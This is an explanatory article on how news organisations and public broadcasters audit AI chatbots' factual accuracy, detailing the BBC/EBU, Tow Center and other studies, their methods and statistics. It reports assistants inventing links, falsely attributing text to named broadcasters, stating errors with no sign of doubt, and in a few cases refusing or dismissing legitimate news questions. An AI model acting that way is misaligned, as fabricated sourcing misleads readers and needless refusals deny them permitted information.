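# Audits of AI chatbots' factual accuracy by news organisations and public broadcasters

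## What these audits are and the measurement ideas they rely on

In an audit of an AI assistant, an outside party tests a released product by choosing the questions and grading the answers. News organisations, public broadcasters and fact-checkers have tested consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google), Copilot (Microsoft) and Perplexity in this way since at least 2024, using questions about current events. Some auditors also test AI summaries, the generated answers that Google and other search engines place above their ordinary results.

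Published figures differ widely. *Introducing NewsBench*, from the evaluation company Forum AI, put the chance that a leading chatbot's answer about the 2026 US midterm elections would be materially flawed at 90%. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that four of six chatbots picked the right option more than 90% of the time on multiple-choice questions about events the BBC had reported within the previous day. The teams tested partly different models, but a good part of the gap comes from how they designed their tests.

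### How an assistant answers a question about the news

A language model learns from text that ends at a fixed date, so the assistant has to search the web for anything later. When Suzgun and colleagues switched search off for their North American questions, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. Guessing among the five options would have given 20%.

Chatbots rarely search for a question exactly as the user typed it. ChatGPT typically rewrites it into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode may run several related searches for a single question, a technique that Google's *AI features and your website* calls "query fan-out". Errors can enter at this step if the new query omits an important date or place, or repeats something the user misremembered. Suzgun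 and colleagues describe models that accepted a user's false account of an event and then gathered material consistent with it.

In the next step, retrieval, the search system returns pages and the assistant picks some to work from. These pages may be out of date. The BBC's February 2025 report, *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*, found that Copilot answered a question about the Scottish independence debate from a single source, a BBC live page from 2022. Copilot therefore said that Nicola Sturgeon, who had long been out of office, had "recently" launched a referendum campaign. A current page on the right topic can also contain the wrong detail. Suzgun and colleagues asked a question in Hindi about India's share of the world's merchant mariners, which the BBC's Hindi article put at 7%. Models answered from English-language sources that gave 10–12%.

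Most errors seem to start with retrieval, at least for questions about specific details. Of the 1,497 errors in their study, Suzgun and colleagues attributed 38.8% to searches that found nothing useful and 32.7% to searches that found a related source with different details. Three AI models classified the errors and agreed unanimously on only 54.5% of cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but retrieval would still be the leading cause even if many errors were misclassified. The classification also can't distinguish a weak search index from a weak model, because the model writes the queries and selects the sources.

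In the synthesis step, the model composes its answer from the retrieved text. It may attach a fact to the wrong person, turn "proposed" into "enacted", or rely on its training instead of the retrieved text. Such faults made up about 19% of the errors in the same study, and the remaining 9% were malformed answers that the scoring program could not read. The model can also alter quotations. The BBC checked Perplexity's version of a statement by the family of the singer Liam Payne against its own article and found "loving" where the family had written "funny".

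Finally, the assistant attaches links. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026), a study of how AI search platforms select and use sources, points out that a link can be present and still fail to support the sentence beside it. Copilot's answer to a question about shoplifting cited a BBC article for police "days of action" with plain-clothes officers, but the article mentioned neither. BBC reviewers traced some of the material to a police website that the answer did not cite. Such an answer is *ungrounded*, whether or not it is true, because its linked pages do not fully support it. OpenAI advises users to open cited sources and check them, and Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns that the summaries "can and will make mistakes". Across six models, Suzgun and colleagues found no significant correlation between how often a model cited sources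 and how often it was right, although six models are too few to rule one out.

### Who runs the audits, and how many people get news this way

Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* was one of the first of these audits. The institute, the University of Oxford's journalism research centre, collected 300 answers to 100 election questions in the two weeks before the UK general election of July 2024. The BBC followed in December 2024 with an early large study of general news. It tested whether assistants answered accurately and represented BBC articles faithfully, since its earlier research had suggested that people trust an answer more when it cites the BBC, even if the answer is wrong. In 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service media, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which examined whether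 the faults the BBC had found extended across countries and languages.

Newspapers and journalism schools have run narrower tests. The New York Times examined Google's AI Overviews, and the Tow Center at Columbia University's journalism school tested whether chatbots could identify the article a passage came from. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests chatbots with false claims already in circulation. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact started its own programme because it saw no independent, public-interest way to evaluate these products.

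Several of these auditors have a stake in the outcome. The EBU and BBC published their error rates together with demands for more control over how AI companies use publishers' content and for greater prominence for public service media. This is a reason to look closely at how they counted errors, though it does not make their counts wrong.

Chatbots remain a minor but growing source of news. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* (2026) draws on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that 10% of respondents used AI chatbots for news weekly, up from 7% in 2025, while only 1% called AI their main source. Weekly use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe. Press Gazette noted that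 use for news was not rising in the UK and the US.

A separate survey by the same institute found a similar level of use and covers more years. In *AI is becoming an information gateway*, Simon (2026) reported that 9% of respondents in six countries used AI for news, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024. Far more (57%) had seen or used AI-generated search answers in the previous week.

How people use chatbots matters for judging the tests. The Reuters Institute found that among people who use them for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, 35% get the latest news and 33% ask whether a source is reliable. Across 27 markets, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source. By these rounded, self-reported figures, about half of users do not routinely open the source, so they would miss a link that does not support the chatbot's answer.

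### The five choices behind every result

An auditor has to decide which questions to ask, which product to test and how to access it, what counts as a failure, who grades the answers, and what to compare the result with. Some of these decisions can change the headline figure by tens of percentage points.

The EBU and BBC drew their 30 shared questions from real audience searches, without regard to difficulty. The share of answers with a significant issue other than sourcing ranged from 9% for the question of how many countries will host the 2026 football World Cup to 48% for the question of whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The same products would have scored better on a list with more questions like the World Cup one. The assistants also received each question in a new chat, so the test did not reproduce conversations in which people ask several questions in a row.

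Some testers look for weaknesses by asking *false-premise questions*, which assume something untrue. For example, Suzgun and colleagues asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative programme for the US government, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The figure in the news came from the Center for Progressive Reform. Four models that scored 88–96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% and 70% on questions altered in this way. The researchers treat the result as a test of robustness, meaning how well a model handles a mistaken question. Estimating how often users get wrong answers would also require knowing how often they ask such questions.

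An assistant's brand name can cover several versions, and the audits tested different ones. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in December 2024. In May and June 2025, the EBU and BBC used free versions on default settings because they reasoned that most people use the assistants that way. They left out Google's AI Overviews, which often did not appear for current news questions. In both studies, broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test, which gave the assistants better access to those sites than usual.

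The *access route* is the way a tester reaches the model, through the consumer app or website or through the developer interface (API), which lets a program send the questions. Using the API makes it practical to ask thousands of questions, but the answers may differ from those an app user sees. Suzgun and colleagues sent their questions through the API from servers in the United States, and acknowledge that this location may have steered Hindi questions towards English-language sources.

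The threshold for failure can affect an audit's results as much as the product tested. In the BBC and EBU studies, a *significant issue* is a fault that materially affects the aspect under review; for accuracy, that means an error that could materially mislead the reader. In the EBU and BBC study, 45% of answers failed by this standard, and the figure rises to 81% if answers with "some issues" are included. Question format also affects results. On a single day's questions, Suzgun and colleagues recorded 86.9% accuracy with multiple-choice options and about 70–71% when the models had to write their own answers.

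The 45% is a *composite rate*, the share of answers that fail at least one of several criteria. No single criterion in that study had a failure rate above 31%. Composite rates rise quickly as criteria are added. If an answer has a 10% chance of failing each of five independent criteria, it has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of failing at least one. The 90% from Forum AI is also a composite, covering factual errors, partisan lean and citations to foreign state-controlled media. On topics relevant to voting, about one answer in three contained a factual error. A composite measures how many answers have some fault, so a reader who wants to know how many are false needs the accuracy figure alone.

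Grading is also difficult because many faults are matters of judgement. The EBU and BBC used 271 journalists, who did not know which assistant had produced an answer. Journalists know the subject, but they were also judging how the assistants treated their own organisations' work, and in the earlier BBC study many reviewed answers that cited articles they had written. Forum AI instead used AI judges, which it adjusted until they reached 86% agreement with a consensus of human experts.

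*Grader agreement* is how often two graders give the same answer the same rating. Since some matches occur by luck, researchers often correct for chance with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much graders agree beyond what chance would produce, from 0 for agreement no better than chance to 1 for perfect agreement. If two graders agree on 80% of answers and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is 0.6. A raw percentage is hard to interpret without the failure rate, because if nine answers in ten fail, two graders who assigned ratings at random in that proportion would still agree 82% of the time. The BBC reported "moderate" agreement from a small test using a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. The three AI graders that Suzgun and colleagues used for written answers reached a kappa of 0.915, but their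 task of matching each answer to a known correct one was easier, and they could all have made the same mistakes.

To judge whether people should use something other than a chatbot, an auditor needs both the chatbot's failure rate and a *baseline*, the result of an alternative on the same task. A chatbot that gets 10% of questions wrong is an improvement for people who would get 15% wrong with a search engine. Suzgun and colleagues could not arrange a human baseline in real time alongside their daily tests. In *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead tested how using AI to find political information affected people's knowledge, which grading answers alone cannot reveal. Auditors sometimes choose not to let readers compare products. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that the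 company withholds scores for individual chatbots because it regards the problem as industry-wide.

Any comparison also has to allow for chance. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that would contain the true rate in 95 of 100 repeated samples. For a failure rate p among n independent answers, a common approximation is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). EBU and BBC gave no interval, but their 45% of 2,709 answers gives one of roughly 43% to 47%. This interval is too narrow because the answers were not independent. About 90 of them addressed each of the 30 questions, and even a weak tendency for answers to the same question to share faults (a correlation of 0.05) would widen the margin of error from about two percentage points to more than four. Estimates from small subsamples are far less certain. The BBC's finding that 13% of quotations from its articles were faulty comes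 from dividing eight faulty quotations by 62 answers, which gives an interval of about 7% to 23% by a method suited to small samples.

### Audits and benchmarks

A benchmark is a static or regularly updated set of questions with a fixed scoring rule, meant for use on many models. It is useful because a developer can run the same test on each new version and compare the scores. An audit describes particular products on particular dates, including the search settings and source links a user would have encountered.

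News is hard to test with a fixed benchmark because the correct answers change. The answer to "Who is the Pope?", one of the questions in the EBU and BBC study, had changed only weeks before testing began. The organisers told graders to judge each response by the facts on the day the assistant produced it.

Audits and benchmarks overlap when an outside body tests released products on a repeating schedule. Forum AI calls NewsBench both an audit and a benchmark, and plans to keep adding new questions and model versions. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes the first phase of the charity's benchmark, in which it put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks and staff manually graded repeated answers to 22 of the questions. Suzgun and colleagues released their code and data, so other researchers can reuse the method, but they can't search the web as it stood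 in February 2026.

Human grading makes this kind of repetition slow. By the time the EBU and BBC published their report in October 2025, the default model in the free version of ChatGPT had changed from GPT-4o to a basic version of GPT-5. The EBU (2025) called ongoing independent monitoring essential and said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

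## The BBC and European Broadcasting Union studies of news answers

For its first study, the BBC put 100 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on 5 and 6 December 2024. The questions, such as "What caused the Valencia floods?" and "Is vaping bad for you?", covered topics people had searched for on Google over the previous year. The BBC left out topics that later events had overtaken, and favoured questions from people trying to understand a subject over requests for a single fact or figure. It started a new chat for each question and began the prompt with "Use BBC News sources where possible".

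Forty-five BBC journalists graded 362 answers, each in their own field. They saw the answers in random order and without the companies' names. They rated each answer on seven criteria: accuracy, attribution of sources, impartiality, separation of opinion from fact, editorialisation (comment that the cited source does not contain), context, and representation of BBC content. The options were "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" and "don't know". Gemini refused to answer 12 questions, most of which named prominent politicians, and Perplexity refused one, so there was nothing to grade in those cases.

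The journalists found a significant issue in 51% of the answers and at least a minor one in 91%. Pete Archer, who directs the BBC's generative AI programme, told Borchardt (2025) that the BBC had expected a degree of inaccuracy, "but perhaps not as high as we found".

The BBC also counted mistakes in answers that drew on its own articles. Journalists found 45 wrong dates, numbers and other factual statements, and the BBC reported that 19% of the answers citing it had introduced factual errors. That percentage is the 45 errors divided by the 240 such answers in the BBC's tables. One answer can contain several errors, so the share of answers with an error may be lower. The BBC also divided faults by answers to get its 13% figure for faulty quotations, so that figure may be too high as well.

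One Perplexity answer combined these faults. Asked what had happened to the broadcaster Michael Mosley, who died on a Greek island in June 2024, Perplexity dated his disappearance to 30 October and the discovery of his body to 3 November. It also mentioned a series due for posthumous broadcast in October, which by those dates would have been before he died. The answer quoted a police source accurately, but the words came from a BBC article it did not link. The BBC counts this as a faulty quotation, as it does altered wording, although a wrong link mainly stops readers from checking a quotation rather than misleading them about what someone said.

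### How the second study worked

Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, took part in the second study. All of them used the same 30 "core" questions. The EBU and BBC chose these from a long list of audience searches, keeping the ones on which the most participants had published something an assistant could use. Eighteen broadcasters translated the questions, while the BBC, Canada's CBC, Deutsche Welle and the American network NPR asked them in English.

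This selection probably made the test easier in two ways. It favoured widely covered global stories, such as Donald Trump's tariffs and the Los Angeles fires, over local ones on which an assistant might find only one article. The organisers also had to choose the stories well in advance so that 22 newsrooms could prepare. They acknowledged that the test therefore included fewer stories that were still developing when the assistants answered. Assistants are known to struggle with such stories.

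The broadcasters collected answers from the free versions of the same four products between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The default model was GPT-4o in ChatGPT and 2.5 Flash in Gemini; Copilot and Perplexity did not let free users choose a model. The Finnish broadcaster Yle asked the questions in both Finnish and Swedish, which brought the total to 23 sets of 30 questions. With four assistants, there were 2,760 possible answers, but refusals, failed collections and absent graders reduced this to 2,709. Some broadcasters added "custom" questions on national stories. Journalists graded 353 answers to these, which are not included in the headline figures.

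Every question again began with a request for particular sources. The recommended wording was "Use [broadcaster] sources where possible", but Radio France and the Belgian broadcaster RTBF dropped "where possible", which made the request more like an instruction. Radio-Canada asked the assistants to prioritise its sources if they were available.

Some assistants made little use of the broadcasters' sites even though the broadcasters had lifted their technical blocks. Radio-Canada counted 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers and found that 58% were Wikipedia pages. This may be because Radio-Canada's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but the EBU and BBC could not establish that.

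The 271 journalists, again grading blind, used the same four options as in the first study to rate answers on five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, opinion versus fact, editorialisation and context. Under accuracy, they also assessed separately whether direct quotations matched the source. Any answer without a link to a specific page automatically counted as having a significant sourcing issue.

The journalists who graded the answers received written and video instructions, with examples of the difference between "some" and "significant" issues. A project team at each broadcaster then checked that the evidence supported every issue rated significant, and a central team reviewed the data again. These checks should have removed many unjustified complaints, but they would have been less likely to catch errors that the journalists had missed. The journalists could plausibly have missed some, because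 they reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. The EBU and BBC published no figure for agreement between graders.

### Results by criterion and assistant

The table shows the percentage of answers with a significant issue. The top row gives the rates published by the EBU and BBC, and the other rows are calculated from the raw counts in their appendix. The last column gives each rate excluding Gemini.

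| Significant issue with | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All four | Without Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 36 | 37 | 76 | 30 | 45 | about 34 |
| Sourcing | 24 | 15 | 72 | 15 | 31 | 18 |
| General accuracy | 20 | 18 | 14 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| Direct quotations (answers that contain any) | 11 | 4 | 20 | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| Opinion presented as fact | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
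| Editorialisation (answers that refer to the broadcaster) | 4 | 3 | 11 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Context | 10 | 23 | 13 | 10 | 14 | 14 |

Sourcing problems contributed most to the overall failure rate of 45%. Of the 2,709 answers, 848 (31%) had a significant sourcing issue, and Gemini produced 483 of those. Of the other three products' 2,034 answers, 365 (18%) had one. Without Gemini, the overall failure rate would have been about 34%.

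Sourcing errors ranged from irrelevant links to invented ones. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK found that Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all produced plausible addresses for pages that did not exist. Some of these pointed to the participating broadcasters' sites, and NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly deleted an article on a contentious subject. Perplexity tended to list too many sources. For a question about the "Gulf of America", it listed nine pages from the Flemish broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. The unused pages included a 2012 report on a mumps outbreak.

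The published figure for answers with serious accuracy problems is 20%, which combines general accuracy with the accuracy of quotations. On general accuracy alone, 464 of 2,709 answers (17%) had serious problems. Journalists found no accuracy problem in 1,364 answers, about half the total, and only minor inaccuracies in another 31%.

Many of the inaccuracies came from old information. In answer to a Dutch question about who the Pope was, Copilot named Francis as the current Pope and then gave the date of his death. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC article to say that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. In other cases, the assistant misreported a current source. Gemini wrote that Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited described the tariffs as a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking.

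Some of the published examples are more debatable. ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", where the source had suggested a lack of "preparation". The Spanish broadcaster RTVE considered this a very relevant nuance, but other editors might have let it pass. The EBU and BBC do not give the rating for each example, so it is unclear whether this one counted as significant. The example shows how much the 17% depends on journalists' judgement of which errors were minor and which were material.

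Context and opinion are harder to grade, but two examples show why journalists wanted them in the rubric. When VRT asked about climate change, ChatGPT said it had intensified 25 of 219 "analyzed" extreme weather events in 2024. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to study only 29, of which climate change had intensified 25. The answer implies a share of 11%, but the share among the events studied was 86%. Copilot presented an opinion as fact when it described NATO membership as the best security guarantee in modern history. Its Czech source was an interview in which a politician had said so.

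Copilot did worst on context, with significant issues in 23% of its answers. The Swedish broadcaster SVT attributed this to length, since Copilot gave the shortest answers of the four chatbots and left no room for the background that a complicated subject needs.

### Gemini's mixed record on accuracy

Gemini had by far the worst overall score but the fewest significant failures on general accuracy, with 94 in 675 answers, compared with 111 for Perplexity, 124 for Copilot and 135 for ChatGPT. Without Gemini, the study's failure rate on general accuracy rises from 17% to 18%. The main complaint about Gemini was that readers could not trace where its statements came from, so its overall failure rate of 76% does not mean that most of what it wrote was false.

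Gemini's advantage on accuracy is also smaller than it appears from the counts. The gap between its 14% and Perplexity's 16% could be due to chance. Gemini had more *minor* inaccuracies than any other product, and journalists judged 48% of its answers free of accuracy problems, close to ChatGPT's 47% and below the 53–54% for Copilot and Perplexity. It also had the most trouble with quotations. When the EBU and BBC combined quotations with general accuracy, all four assistants fell between 18% and 22%.

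Vagueness may have helped Gemini's score on general accuracy. RTBF found that some answers, mainly from Copilot and Gemini, were overly vague, and a vague answer contains fewer statements that can be wrong. Missing links may also have helped, because a journalist with no source to open may overlook an error. The published data can't show whether either effect occurred.

The composite rate counts a failed answer once, however many criteria it fails. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini replied with material from a satirical radio segment, including a lewd joke about Musk's right arm, and didn't indicate that it was satire. It also altered a quotation from the segment and linked to a video from The Telegraph, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information. The composite rate treats this answer the same as a correct answer that has no link.

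The 45% figure is best read as the share of answers that fell materially short of a public broadcaster's editorial standards on at least one point. About one answer in six (17%) was materially wrong, or 20% when quotations are included.

### Results by question and by broadcaster

The EBU and BBC ranked the questions by how often answers had a significant issue other than sourcing. The question about a trade war ranked highest (48%), followed by how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake (47%), and why the United States had bombed Yemen and how Trump had calculated his tariffs (both 46%). The next two were questions that invite a judgement, whether the Hungarian leader Viktor Orbán was a dictator (40%) and whether climate change was getting better (38%). With about 90 answers per question, each figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the order of the top four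 means little. The gap between those four and the easiest questions is far too large to be due to chance.

The question about the March 2025 earthquake shows why even a simple request for a number can go wrong. The death toll had changed repeatedly as reports came in, and several assistants also cited an early US Geological Survey estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths. Perplexity described those figures as not officially confirmed, which makes a forecast sound like an unconfirmed count. RTVE thought the answer should have said that the agency's model gave a 35% probability of a toll in that range.

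Easy questions still produced a fair number of failures. The rate was 14% for where Elon Musk comes from, 18% for whether Türkiye is in the EU, and 16% for why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. On the astronaut question, Gemini told two broadcasters, in Finnish and in Portuguese, that the premise was mistaken and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. This error is the reverse of accepting a false premise, and an over-cautious product could make it more often.

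Assistants refused outright to answer 17 of the 3,113 core and custom questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in the first study. Copilot refused a question from NRK about a doctor accused of abusing patients in a small Norwegian town, which was among the biggest Norwegian news stories of the year. A filter for sensitive subjects may have blocked the question. The EBU and BBC suspected that assistants had become more willing to answer regardless of whether they could answer well. The lower refusal rate is consistent with that explanation, but the rate would also fall if the products had become better at finding answers.

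Results varied widely between broadcasters. The EBU's press release for the study, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), described the problem as occurring regardless of language or territory. All the participants found significant issues, but the rate ranged from 26% to 67%. For accuracy issues, the range was 8% to 40%. Some variation is inevitable because each broadcaster graded only about 118 core answers. But if the true rate had been 45% everywhere, nearly all the results should have fallen between about 36% and 54%.

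Chance alone therefore cannot explain the differences between broadcasters, so either the answers or the grading must have differed. Language is one possible explanation. Across the whole study, answers in English were more likely to include at least one link, which a program can detect without anyone's judgement. But broadcasters that worked in the same language also reported different results. Deutsche Welle, which asked its questions in English, found notable flaws in 53% of its answers and accuracy problems in 29%, according to its own summary of the EBU and BBC study. The BBC's rates were 37% and 25%, from a sample that also included its custom questions. The assistants may have been able to read some broadcasters' websites more easily than others, or Deutsche Welle's journalists may have been stricter. The organisers cautioned that they had not designed the study to compare countries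 or languages.

They also suggested that a chatbot's answer might depend on where the question comes from. ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that Trump's trade war was aimed mainly at Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told VRT in Belgium that it was aimed mainly at the European Union. This example is weak evidence because the two answers came from different products, in different languages, after requests for different broadcasters' sources, and any of these could explain the contrast.

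### What the source prefix did to the results

Most people probably don't tell an assistant whose journalism to use. The broadcasters did so in a prefix to their questions because they wanted to see how the assistants handled their work. The prefix served that purpose, since about 82% of the answers in the second study referred to the participating broadcaster's content. Journalists found that 15% of those answers misrepresented the content through a significant inaccuracy or a faulty quotation.

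The request allowed the assistants to use more than one publisher, and graders did not mark answers down for doing so. In the first study, Perplexity cited at least one BBC page in every answer, ChatGPT and Copilot in 70% of answers, and Gemini in 53%.

But the prefix also allowed failures that an ordinary question would rarely produce. Perplexity told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that RTP had nothing on why people hated Tesla, although RTP had published articles on the subject. When the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked about Musk's alleged salute, Perplexity found no coverage on GPB's site and concluded that, according to the site, Musk had not made the salute. Radio France's request for its own material may also have steered Gemini towards the satirical segment.

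The prefix may have affected Gemini's sourcing most. In 54% of its answers, Gemini used phrases such as "according to RTVE and other sources" and then linked to another organisation or to nothing. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. In reply to NPR, for example, Gemini described a breakdown as "drawn from NPR sources", but none of the 11 sources it listed were from NPR. The EBU and BBC thought that Gemini might be responding to the prefix by naming the broadcaster without using its pages, but they could not test this because they asked no questions without the prefix.

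A rough calculation shows how much the explanation could matter. Gemini gave no link to any specific page in 42% of its answers, and the automatic rule counts all of these as significant sourcing issues. If the prefix had caused all of Gemini's other sourcing failures and had no effect on missing links, Gemini's rate of significant sourcing issues without the prefix would have been 42% instead of 72%, and the rate for all four assistants about 24% instead of 31%. Gemini would still have been the worst of the four by a wide margin.

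The prefix could also have affected the links. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked whether Türkiye was in the EU, Gemini replied that such a well-known fact did not need a link to a recent NOS article. A plain question might have produced a link to another site, or no link.

The prefix may also have improved some answers by pointing the assistants towards professional reporting and away from weaker material, such as the Reddit thread that ChatGPT used to explain support for the far-right AfD in eastern Germany. The other three assistants received the same request without developing Gemini's habit, so the prefix can't be the whole cause. A person who trusts a particular broadcaster might well ask for its reporting by name, and would then face the same false attributions.

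The lifted blocks and the prefix made the conditions in the studies unusual. City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* reports that some AI tools appear to have excluded the BBC after it threatened legal action against Perplexity for using its journalism without permission. In everyday use, such a tool would have fewer chances to misquote the BBC but would have to rely on other sources for the same events. The studies can't show whether its answers would be better or worse.

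### Whether the assistants improved between the two rounds

The BBC was the only broadcaster to grade answers in both rounds, so the EBU and BBC compared its 362 answers from the first with 237 from the second. About half of the second group came from the BBC's custom questions. The share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The margin of error for a difference between two independent samples is approximately:

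1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers. The overall rate fell by 14 percentage points with a margin of 8, so the data would fit a true fall of anywhere from 6 to 22 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this. Significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%. This 6-point fall is within the margin of 7, so it could easily arise between two samples even if the assistants had not improved. Both margins would be somewhat wider if answers to the same question tended to share faults.

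The first set of numbers is inconsistent. The BBC reported that its journalists reviewed 362 answers, but its results tables add up to only 323, and the 31% for accuracy is 100 of those 323. Using the smaller number widens the margins by less than half a point and does not change either conclusion.

Almost all of the apparent gain in accuracy came from Gemini, whose rate fell from 46% to 25%. The combined rate for the other three assistants was 27% in the first round (67 of 251 answers) and about 25% in the second. ChatGPT did not improve, which is less surprising because it used GPT-4o in both rounds. Gemini's fall exceeds its margin of error, but its second-round figure is based on only about 60 answers.

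The evidence of improvement is stronger for other criteria. Significant problems with context fell from 22% to 13%, and problems in separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. Both changes are larger than chance would normally produce. Journalists also had the impression that fewer answers ended with an opinionated conclusion, such as Copilot's remark in the first round that the Labour Party's programme was "a comprehensive plan".

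Several differences between the two rounds make it hard to say how much of the overall fall reflects better products. One is the switch from paid to free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity. If paid versions give better answers, the comparison understates how much those three improved. Gemini, which gained the most in accuracy, was the only product the BBC had not tested in a paid version in the first round.

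The other changes probably made the second round look better. The first set of questions sought explanations, while the second included simple facts such as the number of countries hosting the World Cup. The first round's 51% combined seven ratings, and the second study dropped two of them, impartiality and the representation of BBC content. Significant impartiality issues had affected 15% of first-round answers. Many of these answers presumably had other faults too, but dropping a criterion can only lower the combined rate or leave it unchanged. The second study's project teams also checked every significant issue after the journalists had finished, and the BBC described no such check in its account of the first round.

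Counting the answers without links avoids most of these difficulties because it requires no judgement about quality. In the first round, 25 answers to the BBC's questions contained no link to a source, and most of them came from Gemini. In the second round, only one answer to the BBC's questions had no link. Journalists still found significant sourcing issues in 47% of Gemini's answers to the BBC, about the same as before, because many of its links did not support the text or the attribution. Other broadcasters did not see the same progress on links, and 42% of Gemini's answers in the full study had none.

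### No third round so far

The EBU appears not to have published another round by early December 2026, although individual members may have run tests in their own languages. Its follow-up work has dealt with the existing results. The EBU (2025) offered a workshop on the News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit, a guide to good answers and common errors that it had released with the study. In July 2026, at an event alongside a United Nations meeting on AI governance in Geneva, it called for AI companies to be accountable for the accuracy of generated news. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reported this call and cited the same 45%, 31% and 20% figures, which came from answers that were by then 13 months old.

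Human grading is slow, which helps to explain the gap. For later tests, the EBU and BBC wanted more varied and more adversarial questions. These would reveal more about the chatbots' weaknesses, but a new failure rate would be directly comparable with the 45% only if the organisers also repeated the original questions and scoring rules.

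## The Tow Center test of whether chatbots can identify a news article

Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave chatbots a passage from a news article and asked where it came from. Grading the answers takes much less judgement than in the BBC and EBU studies, where journalists had to decide what was misleading. *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2024) first used the test, on ChatGPT alone. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar extended it to eight tools in February 2025 and published the results that March in the same magazine, as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

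### How the test worked

The researchers picked 20 publishers with different positions on AI. Some blocked AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, while others allowed them. Some had licensing deals with AI companies, and others were suing them. The researchers drew ten articles at random from each publisher and chose a passage from each article by hand. They used only passages for which a Google search returned the original article among the first three results.

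The Tow Center researchers then gave all 200 passages to each of eight tools, for a total of 1,600 queries, and asked for the article's headline, original publisher, date and web address. The tools were ChatGPT Search, Copilot, Gemini, the free and paid versions of Perplexity, the search product of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and two versions of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

The researchers graded every answer by hand on whether it gave the right article, publisher and web address, but not the date. They labelled an answer "Correct" if all three details were right, "Correct but Incomplete" if some were right and the rest missing, "Partially Incorrect" if some were right and others wrong, and "Completely Incorrect" if all three were wrong or missing. They used "Not Provided" when the answer gave no information and "Crawler Blocked" when the publisher had blocked the tool's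 crawler.

ChatGPT identified only one of the ten passages from the San Francisco Chronicle. In that case it named the publisher but gave no link, so the answer was Correct but Incomplete. If it had added an invented link, the answer would have been Partially Incorrect, even though it named the right article. If it had also named the wrong article and newspaper, the answer would have been Completely Incorrect.

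### Results by tool

Overall, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. The table gives the main results that Columbia Journalism Review reported for each tool's 200 queries.

| Tool | Result |
|---|---|
| Perplexity (free) | 37% of answers wrong |
| Perplexity Pro ($20 a month) | More right answers than the free version, but also more wrong ones |
| ChatGPT Search | 134 articles (67%) wrongly identified; never declined to answer |
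| DeepSeek Search | 115 passages (58%) credited to the wrong source |
| Copilot | Declined more queries than it answered |
| Gemini | One completely correct answer; more than half of answers had invented or broken links |
| Grok 2 | Often linked to a publisher's homepage instead of the article |
| Grok 3 ($40 a month) | 94% of answers wrong; 154 links led to error pages |

With 200 queries per tool, each failure rate has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the gap between Perplexity and ChatGPT is far too large to be due to chance. The overall failure rate weights all tools equally, regardless of how many people use each one. Without Grok 3, which did worst, it would still be above 55%.

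Grok 3's 94% error rate probably overstates how often it failed to identify a passage's source. Even when Grok identified the right article, it often gave a made-up URL, and the scoring rules treat such an answer as partly wrong. A reader with the correct headline and publisher could still find the article with an ordinary search.

The lack of warning troubled the researchers more than the errors did. They had not expected the tools to trace every passage, but had expected them to admit when they couldn't. ChatGPT used phrases such as "it's possible", or said it could not locate the article, in only 15 of its 200 answers. At least 119 of its 134 wrong identifications therefore came with no sign of doubt.

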